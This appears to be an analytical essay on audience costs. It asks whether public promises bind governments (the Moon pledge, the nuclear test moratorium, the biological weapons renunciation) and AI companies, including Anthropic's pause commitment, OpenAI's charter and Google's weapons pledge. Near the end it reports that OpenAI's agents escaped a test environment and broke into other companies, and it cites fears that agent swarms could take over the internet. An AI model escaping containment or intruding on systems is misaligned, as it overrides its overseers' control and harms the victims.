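Snyder and Borghard conclude that leaders usually keep their threats vague and that publics care more about the results of a policy than about consistency. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military response. Leaders who later wanted to retreat could say that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that some milder measure had carried out the threat.

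New facts can also let a government back out of a public commitment. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there after all. This is a real example of the excuse that worked so well in the survey by Levy and colleagues.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012) after studying about a dozen great-power crises. *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev, 2012) summarizes his argument as three claims: democratic leaders avoid tying their hands, their opponents ignore it when they do, and other factors explain the outcomes better.

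Trachtenberg later used a different method and looked for cases in which historians describe a leader as trapped by public statements. Historians rarely care about political scientists' theories, so when they independently reach that view, the case deserves a closer look. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to two presidents. Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy, despite his strong public rhetoric, did not feel bound to prevent South Vietnam's defeat no matter what it took. Bronwyn Lewis argues that Richard Nixon, who made similar statements, wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's collapse. Richard Betts, who commented on both essays, was only half convinced, because a president can plan to withdraw without victory and still not plan to accept defeat. The distinction matters for AI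 because a government might be willing to slow down but not to let a rival win.

Earlier statistical studies had found that democracies' threats work better than other states' threats, as Fearon expected. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) questioned this evidence. They found that the data behind these studies contained few successful democratic threats and that many of the disputes involved no threat. In data on explicit demands backed by force, democracies were no more successful than other states.

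### The defenders' replies

Slantchev replies that Trachtenberg's claims conflict. If leaders faced no penalty for breaking a public commitment, they would have no reason to avoid making one. And if commitments constrain leaders, it is odd that opponents would consistently fail to notice. Snyder and Borghard would answer that leaders have other reasons to be vague, since an ultimatum can provoke an enemy or encourage a reckless ally. Slantchev accepts that such reasons exist, but still reads leaders' caution as a sign that they fear a penalty.

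He also finds penalties in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. When Germany then settled for much less than the public had hoped, the government suffered heavily at home. In 1898, during a confrontation with France at Fashoda on the Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his diplomatic letters and could make no concessions afterward. Snyder and Borghard interpret Fashoda differently, because the British public was furious before Salisbury published anything.

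The finding about democracies is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. As Slantchev points out, Fearon's model assumes only that leaders face a penalty. Fearon added the working hypothesis that the penalty is larger in democracies. Downes and Sechser's results could therefore mean that nobody faces a penalty, or that dictators face one too.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives can settle the question. A leader who made a public threat in order to commit himself would have good reason not to record that motive, since the public might not punish him for backing down if it found out. They are also unconvinced by the evidence for audience costs, partly because most people know little about foreign policy.

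Other researchers use statistical models to estimate penalties that leaders avoided. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* criticizes Snyder and Borghard for ignoring selection bias, and Downes and Sechser for using a truncated data set. It infers the penalties from how states behave in disputes. The results suggest that leaders of all kinds face penalties and that democratic leaders face larger ones, sometimes large enough to make war preferable to a concession. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated a separate penalty for each country from its pattern of starting, escalating and abandoning disputes over time. But such estimates are reliable only if leaders make decisions the way the model assumes. If leaders stand firm because they care about the disputed land, and the model omits that motive, researchers could mistake their determination for fear of the public.

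The skeptics have shown that a vague commitment is easy to escape and that an unpopular one may be safe to abandon. But leaders rarely break clear commitments to popular goals, so there is little evidence that doing so is harmless. A president who promised to win the AI race would be most constrained if voters strongly wanted to win and could tell if America stopped trying.

### Audiences in dictatorships

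Jessica Weeks concluded that most dictatorships can signal resolve about as well as democracies after comparing how often targets resisted military challenges from different kinds of government in past disputes. Targets should resist less if they believe that the challenging government's own elites or voters would punish it for backing down. Many of the disputes in such data include no explicit threat, a weakness that Downes and Sechser identified in similar work.

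If Weeks is right, an AI declaration by a group of senior Chinese officials who could replace one another would be more binding than one by a single dominant leader. Foreign governments would have trouble telling which kind of leadership they were dealing with, because Chinese leaders settle their disagreements in private.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe surveyed ordinary citizens in China in two experiments about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of what Weiss and Dafoe call bluster, vague threats that the government never carries out. Approval also rose when the government justified its restraint by pointing to future success.

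If Chinese citizens think about AI in the same way, their government could gain support by talking about technological greatness in general terms and lose little of that support by slowing down. It could say that patience now would make China stronger later. Promising to overtake the United States by a particular year would be riskier.

Weiss's earlier research suggests that the Chinese government sometimes fears its own public. It allowed large anti-American protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss argues that allowing protests makes a hard line more believable, because crowds can turn against a government that gives way, and that preventing them signals a willingness to compromise. No comparable crowds have demanded that China win an AI race, so foreign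 governments can't use China's handling of protests to judge how far a declaration binds its leaders.

Audience costs also depend on how well a dictatorship understands the politics of its rivals. Some scholars argue that Mao Zedong misread India in 1959, when he took criticism in the Indian press as proof that the Indian government supported rebels in Tibet. A Chinese leader who understood American politics as poorly might not realize how much trouble Congress would give a president who abandoned a promise.

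### The Moon pledge

Snyder and Borghard left out commitments that leaders make well before a crisis, and most declarations about AI are of this kind. Cold War commitments about technology are a closer comparison.

On May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. Unlike the promise to win the AI race, the pledge had a deadline. Kennedy was addressing Congress, voters, and foreign governments that were comparing the two superpowers. Missing the deadline would have been a public humiliation, and giving up would have let opponents say that he had conceded space to the Soviet Union.

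Kennedy nevertheless tried to end the race without giving up the landing. Less than two weeks after the speech, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the two countries go to the Moon together. He repeated the idea publicly at the United Nations on September 20, 1963, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition. A joint landing before 1970 would have met the wording of the pledge. A government could similarly keep its promise to build advanced AI while giving up the promise to build it first.

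Kennedy's offer of a joint moon landing with the Soviet Union was unpopular in Congress, which barred NASA from spending money on one without its consent. Congress also cut NASA's budget request by about a tenth, although some members had wanted savings before Kennedy made the offer at the United Nations. Critics objected mainly to cooperating with a Communist rival, and they saw less reason to hurry if the race was over. They did not accuse Kennedy of breaking his word. A president who proposed a joint slowdown in AI might face the same two objections.

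Khrushchev never took up Kennedy's September 1963 offer of a joint expedition to the Moon. That October he said that the Soviet Union was not currently planning to send cosmonauts there. The statement required no sacrifice from Khrushchev, and it had no visible effect on Kennedy, who replied that he "would not make any bets at all upon Soviet intentions" and kept the American program going. His caution was justified, because the Soviet leadership secretly approved a landing program the following August.

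The United States continued the Moon program after Kennedy's death and landed two men on the Moon in July 1969. It is hard to tell how much his pledge contributed. NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 1 percent in 1961 to more than 4 percent in 1966, and at its peak the program employed some 400,000 people, most of them at contractors. Their employers and members of Congress had reason to defend the program whatever Kennedy had said. The Soviet Union was also building a giant rocket, which was visible to American satellites. Public pressure was probably not the main reason the program continued, since Gallup found in 1961 that 58 percent of Americans opposed spending the estimated $40 billion.

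Some signs suggest that Kennedy's pledge mattered in its own right. NASA's budget began to fall after 1966, and Congress cut the projects planned to follow the first landings much more than the landing itself. NASA later canceled the last three planned Moon missions. If contractors' influence alone had been enough to sustain the program, it should have protected this work too. The pledge, made by a president who was later assassinated, covered only the landing. But spending would have fallen anyway once NASA had built most of the rockets, so this is only weak evidence.

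The Soviet Moon program had no public deadline and officially did not exist. After the American landing, Soviet officials said they had never been in a race, and in the 1970s they abandoned the program with little embarrassment. They admitted only in 1989 that it had existed. A government can give up a secret ambition more easily than a public one, but its rival can't respond to a retreat it doesn't know about.

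### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear weapons testing from late 1958 to August 1961 without signing a treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, 1958, when negotiations on a ban were to begin. He said he would extend the halt if the Soviet Union also stopped testing and the talks made progress. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped as well.

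This pledge had a lapse clause, like the conditional promise in the race example, and it soon became looser. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials could later cite this as Western testing.

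On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest explosion ever made. It must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating a test ban.

Soviet citizens could do nothing about Khrushchev's broken promise, so the main audience was foreign. The obvious penalty was condemnation by nonaligned countries, which were the most likely to object and in many cases feared radioactive fallout. Leaders of 25 of these countries were meeting in Belgrade on the day of the first test. They reacted mildly, calling for an end to testing but not condemning the Soviet Union by name, which infuriated Kennedy.

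Foreign opinion seems to have restrained American presidents more than domestic opinion did. Eisenhower and Kennedy both held off on nuclear tests after the formal American commitment not to test had ended, partly because they did not want to be blamed for going first. Kennedy waited even though a July 1961 Gallup poll found that Americans favored resuming tests by about two to one. He ordered underground tests within days of the first Soviet explosion, which removed that concern about blame.

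The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 may have lasted as long as it did mainly because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union at first gave up little by keeping it. All three had carried out many tests in 1958 and needed time to study the results. Over time, their weapons designers had more new ideas to test, and by the summer of 1961 the superpowers were also in a dangerous dispute over Berlin. An AI company that has just finished training a large model would likewise give up little by promising a short pause, but the promise would become harder to keep when the company was ready to train the next one.

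In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium." Yet in June 1963 he promised that it would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and two months later the three governments signed a treaty banning them. The broken promise did not prevent a new agreement, but it made the Americans insist on being able to verify compliance. They could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A secret training run is more like an underground test, since it leaves no fallout for other countries to detect.

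### The biological weapons renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its biological research to defense. He did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. Over the next few years, the United States destroyed its stocks and converted part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, its main biological weapons research center, to cancer research. These steps made restarting the program slower and more expensive, which a speech alone could not have done.

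Nixon's audiences for his promise to give up biological weapons were Congress, allied governments and the countries then negotiating a ban. Breaking it would have brought a scandal at home and accusations of hypocrisy abroad. But a simpler explanation for why the government mostly kept it is that the United States was giving up little. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make them. The case therefore shows only that governments can keep promises to give up things they do not want much. A promise to give up superintelligence would be far harder to keep, because those who want it expect it to be decisive.

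Even this promise was not kept perfectly. In 1975, a Senate investigation found that a CIA official had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The discovery embarrassed the agency and led to public hearings. A promise can thus be broken without any decision by the leader who made it, which could also be a problem in a large AI company.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. It then secretly expanded its own program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but the government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. The Soviet government faced almost no penalty for nearly twenty years because the convention provided for no inspections and Soviet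 citizens and journalists could not expose the breach.

Ken Alibek, who became a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons program before emigrating to the United States, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's promise to give up such weapons. The Soviet Union may have wanted the weapons anyway, but officials who assume that a rival is cheating can justify their own program as keeping up. The United States had destroyed weapons, but it could have made new ones, and no Soviet inspector could check that it had not. An AI company that deleted a dangerous model would have the same trouble convincing its rivals, because they could not be sure that it had deleted every copy.

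## How AI companies have kept and revised their public promises

Software companies have long announced products that they delivered late or never, so evidence on how investors, staff and customers respond to a company's broken promises goes back well before AI.

### Announcing a product before it exists

In the software industry, "vaporware" means a product announced long before it is ready. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. About 47 percent came out more than three months late, and the researchers thought some firms had deliberately announced early to keep competitors away.

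An early announcement can persuade customers to wait instead of buying from someone else, and it can change a rival's plans. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that may falsely announce a product to stop a competitor from developing the same thing. Each firm has only a private estimate of how well the product would sell, so an announcement can backfire if the competitor infers from it that the established firm expects strong sales. Zuckerberg's statement that superintelligence was "now in sight" could have deterred rivals or encouraged them. Alibaba and Microsoft made their own declarations within four months, but both were already investing heavily in AI and might have made them anyway.

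Economists disagree about how much such announcements are worth. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's *Vaporware* (2010) treats them as cheap talk but finds that they can still convey part of the truth about a product when the firm has a reputation to protect. Mukherjee's *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* argues that watchful customers and journalists make vaporware more damaging to the firm afterward.

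Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed a date for introducing a product and found that announcing the delay lowered a firm's market value by 5.25 percent on average, or about $119 million. Only part of this loss was an audience cost, since investors also learned that revenue would arrive later and that development was going badly. The firms had also named a product and a date, which most declarations about superintelligence do not do.

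### Early signals from chatbot releases

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by the Georgetown University research center CSET, was an early attempt to apply signaling theory to AI companies. One of its three case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their first large language models for general use.

In March 2023, after about six months of safety work, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. CSET considered the card a costly signal of concern for safety, but thought ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and its success had pushed competitors to hurry. Anthropic had a similar chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back until others had released comparable products. CSET read this as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up early customers.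 Both signals were mostly sunk costs, so neither committed the company to releasing its next model slowly.

The report caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. Altman complained to her that it criticized OpenAI and praised a competitor. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, citing a lack of candor. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

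This is the clearest case so far of an audience acting together to punish an AI company's leadership, but the employees were not objecting to a broken promise. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the upheaval put that sale at risk.

Anthropic has continued to hold some models back. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. But by then the company had withdrawn its more general promise to pause.

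### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model at each level would need. According to the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready.

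The promise did change Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for a new model, although it was not certain that the model had reached the level that required them. The burden of doing so was reasonable, and Anthropic did not have to stop training.

Anthropic also loosened the policy over time. After the first year, it admitted several small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Another revision, in May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders from whom the stricter safeguards had to protect the company's models.

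The escape clause changed more. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause had come to depend on competitors' actions well before most people noticed.

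On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Its main reason was that if one company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that stopped would be like the player in the race example who keeps a one-sided pledge and gets 2 while the rival gets 7. Anthropic also said that its capability levels had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the American government had become less interested in safety, and that no company could achieve the highest level of security alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

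Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that July, still contains two promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

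Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, or when it can't tell how careful the competitor is. Roussel and colleagues found that a race is most likely when two players are nearly level, so the promises do not apply when they would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

The July version also made a breach slightly harder for some of Anthropic's staff to notice. Previously, all employees with regular security clearance would have seen its full reports on model risks. Now at least 200 employees must see them, and the rest get a version with a few sensitive details removed. Anthropic strengthened another check in April by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to demand an outside review of any report.

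Most of those who reacted to the February change were people who follow AI safety closely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Another called the change a broken promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected the policy to change a lot because it was a new kind of policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now thought AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

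Williams and Freund were less upset, partly because they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. People who already doubted the promise had less trust to lose, which also means the promise had reassured them less.

No one seems to have counted the employees, customers or investors who left Anthropic over the change, so the damage to the company is hard to measure. The lost trust may still matter because Anthropic recruits from the field in which some of the critics work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. This agreement between competitors made Anthropic's excuse easier to accept.

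### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a more demanding promise than a pause in its 2018 charter. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

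In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI removed when it restructured in October 2025.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI. None repeats the company's earlier promise to step aside. Altman wrote that there would probably be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but did not mention the earlier promise. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The nearest thing to a reason in the report is a remark from Altman's blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality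 that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company is legally required to publish it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made publication a condition of not opposing the restructuring, and gave a San Francisco court jurisdiction over any dispute. The agreement does not clearly require OpenAI to follow the charter, but it describes the charter as the principles that the company "will use" to pursue its mission, so a lawyer could argue that ignoring it would be a breach. Under firmer terms in the same agreement, the board may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, and a committee of the nonprofit parent can stop a model's release.

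OpenAI has never had to say whether any competitor met the conditions for its help. Because the promise depends on OpenAI's own opinion of a competitor, the company could easily have kept it without doing anything, by arguing that a rival was not careful enough or not close enough to success.

Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI at the start, sued the company over a related promise, accusing Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission and profiting from it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, a far larger penalty than any fall in public approval. In May 2026 the jury decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise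 (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict cleared the way for the company to sell shares to the public, according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Changing a promise gradually can make it easier to escape a legal penalty for breaking it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company finally dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. The first small revision gives a critic little to complain about, but a critic who waits until the change is obvious may, like Musk, be too late to sue.

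### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google made its best-known promise of restraint under pressure from its employees. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. That June the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

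Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 7 percent of its market value the next day, more than the average loss for a delayed product. The fall was much more likely a reaction to Alphabet's other news from the afternoon of the change than to the removal of the list. The company had reported disappointing growth in its cloud business and plans to spend $75 billion on infrastructure that year.

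Some Google employees objected when the company broke its promise, but they did not protest on the scale of 2018. One possible reason is that staff had less power by then. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company also stood to gain from breaking the promise, since military customers can pay well. Five months after it did so, the Defense Department's AI office included Google in the $200 million awards.

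### Promises that lapse when a rival goes first

Other companies' safeguards also depended on those of their competitors, as Anthropic's did. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed thirteen AI developers' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will handle catastrophic risks. At least six frameworks could be read as allowing weaker safeguards because of what other models could already do.

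| Company | Date of the clause | What could justify weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024, replaced February 2026 | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded September 2025 | At first, other developers not adopting similar rules; later, public models with similar abilities and weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | The danger would exist even without Meta's model |
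| Microsoft | February 2025 | The model adds little to what existing tools can do |
| Amazon | February 2025 | The model adds little to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer's model is highly dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards |

OpenAI's clause allowed it to lower its safeguards only if it said so publicly, the safeguards stayed stricter than the other developer's, and the overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

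These clauses work like the pledge in the race example that lapses when the other side races. Williams and colleagues point out that to apply one properly, a company would need to judge the abilities of a competitor's model, the strength of its safeguards and the effect on total risk. In 2025, Anthropic had trouble deciding whether one of its own models had crossed a threshold. A company that overestimates a competitor's model, or doesn't know about the competitor's secret safeguards, will loosen its own rules for no good reason.

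Williams and colleagues also worry that one careless developer could release all the others from their promises at once, or that many small increases in risk could add up. If each new model raised the risk by 5 percent, and every company considered that too little to matter, the risk would double after about fifteen models. Audiences that punish only broken promises would not react, because no company would have broken its word.

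### How well companies score

Several groups have tried to compare companies' promises with what they wrote or did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by March 2025. The other eight missed a clear public deadline without obvious consequences. Most were smaller or less well known, and few people were monitoring them.

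The published frameworks leave much undecided. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, before it dropped its commitment to pause, with a median of 18 percent. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so standards that no AI company could meet don't alone explain the low scores. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, without saying who would decide. Some had weakened their frameworks over time without explaining why.

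These scores measure the companies' promises, not their behavior. The best comparison for behavior is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 on. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting models against theft was 17 percent, and most companies scored zero. The real figure could be higher, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, but outsiders can't punish failures if they can't tell them from secrecy.

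California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is tiny for a company that spends billions on computing, and the embarrassment of an official finding might hurt more. Because the fine applies to whatever the company has written, it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

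### Retreats from ambition

No leading AI company had publicly given up on superintelligence by August 2026, so nobody knows how investors or staff would react if one did. The selection problem that Schultz described for governments may apply here too. There have been a few smaller retreats.

Safe Superintelligence originally planned to build no other product before superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said this might change, partly because progress could take a long time and partly because people might benefit from seeing powerful AI in use earlier. The company has no publicly traded shares, so his statement could not lower its share price. But one of its founders, Daniel Gross, had already left that summer to join Meta's superintelligence effort. People who join a company to build superintelligence can evidently pursue it elsewhere, which gives the company a reason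 not to look hesitant.

OpenAI has lowered the figure it gives for its planned spending on computing. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The periods are different, so the size of the cut is uncertain. Investors did not seem to mind, and OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding the same month. Some investors had worried that the company was promising more than it could pay for, and a more modest plan may have reassured them. An audience that dislikes a commitment may be glad to see it dropped, like the Americans who disapproved of a threat to raise tariffs.

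Altman's principles of April 2026 kept the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, although Euronews described them as playing down AGI. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026) found that the clause appeared to end on April 27, the same week the principles came out. Until then, saying that AGI had arrived could have had expensive legal effects. An executive can now say so more freely, which makes the statement weaker evidence.

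In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. The incident gave him a very good reason to pause, the kind that removed the penalty for backing out in the survey by Levy and colleagues. The pause also left the company's aim unchanged, so it does not show what would happen if OpenAI stopped over a danger that was less obvious or had not yet harmed anyone.

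### Contracts, debt and staff

A company may keep racing because stopping would ruin it, even if no one remembers what its chief executive said. Suppose it can earn 80 a year by racing and needs computing that costs 60, for a profit of 20. If it slowed down, it would earn 45 and need computing that costs 20, for a profit of 25, so it would slow down. But if it has already signed a contract to pay 60 a year for computing whatever happens, slowing down would lose it 15 a year. The contract makes racing more profitable than slowing down, without any change in the company's declaration or any audience cost.

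The real sums are large enough for this to matter. When Altman gave the figure of $1.4 trillion, he expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to reach only about $20 billion by the end of 2025. The company's largest reported contract was with Oracle, for about $300 billion over five years. In *Our principles*, Altman acknowledged that it looked strange to buy so much computing while revenue was relatively small, and said this was needed to make AI cheap for everyone. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were together on course to spend roughly $650 billion on infrastructure that year.

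Debt adds another pressure, because lenders must be paid on time. In October 2025 Meta arranged a deal with the investment firm Blue Owl, worth about $27 billion and mostly borrowed, to build one data center campus in Louisiana. Meta could probably cover its share from advertising revenue. A company that depends on AI for nearly all its revenue would have more trouble, and might not survive a long pause that its competitors did not join.

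Prospective investors have a different kind of power. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded to promote safety must act like a profit maximizer, because it needs new capital to stay at the frontier. If that is right, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to drop its pause commitment whether or not it had ever declared an ambition to build superintelligence.

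Many people outside the companies now share this dependence. According to Axios, about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record one-third of the country's wealth is in stocks. A president who slowed the race could therefore upset millions of people, even though they had never heard the promise to win it.

Employees can push AI companies toward caution or away from it. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all employees sided with the chief executive when their shares were at risk. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. They said competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Most could sign without giving up their jobs, so the petition is not evidence of how many would accept a lower share price in exchange for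 a slowdown.

A company with contracts of this kind can still stop training more powerful models and use the same data centers to serve customers with the models it already has. It can pay its bills as long as those customers stay, and they would have less reason to leave if competitors had slowed down too. In the example, if a joint slowdown kept revenue at 75, the company would have 15 left each year after paying for its computing, instead of losing 15.

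## The September 2026 calls to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies announced within nine hours of one another that the industry should improve its most capable models more slowly, which the companies call pacing. In July, Altman had said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived. If such declarations commit speakers to racing, then investors, staff, customers or voters should have made these executives regret changing course.

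### How the companies changed course

Employees acted first with a July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The signers thought this could happen too fast for people to understand or control the results.

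By September the petition had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sutskever signed too, although he had founded Safe Superintelligence solely to build superintelligence. He commented that a bad version of the plan could make things worse and that the plan "works only if it is done internationally", a condition that allowed him to sign without slowing his own company down.

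At 10 a.m. on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

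He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems more reliable.

Berkowitz (2026) traced the day's replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis added in the evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct." Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Wu, who had all made their own declarations in 2025, were not among these four.

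Altman had been considering a slowdown before he read the essay. A day earlier, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also held back some of their training.

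### What they asked for and what they took on

In most of these statements, the speakers ask someone else to act. The table separates those requests from the steps the speakers said they would take themselves.

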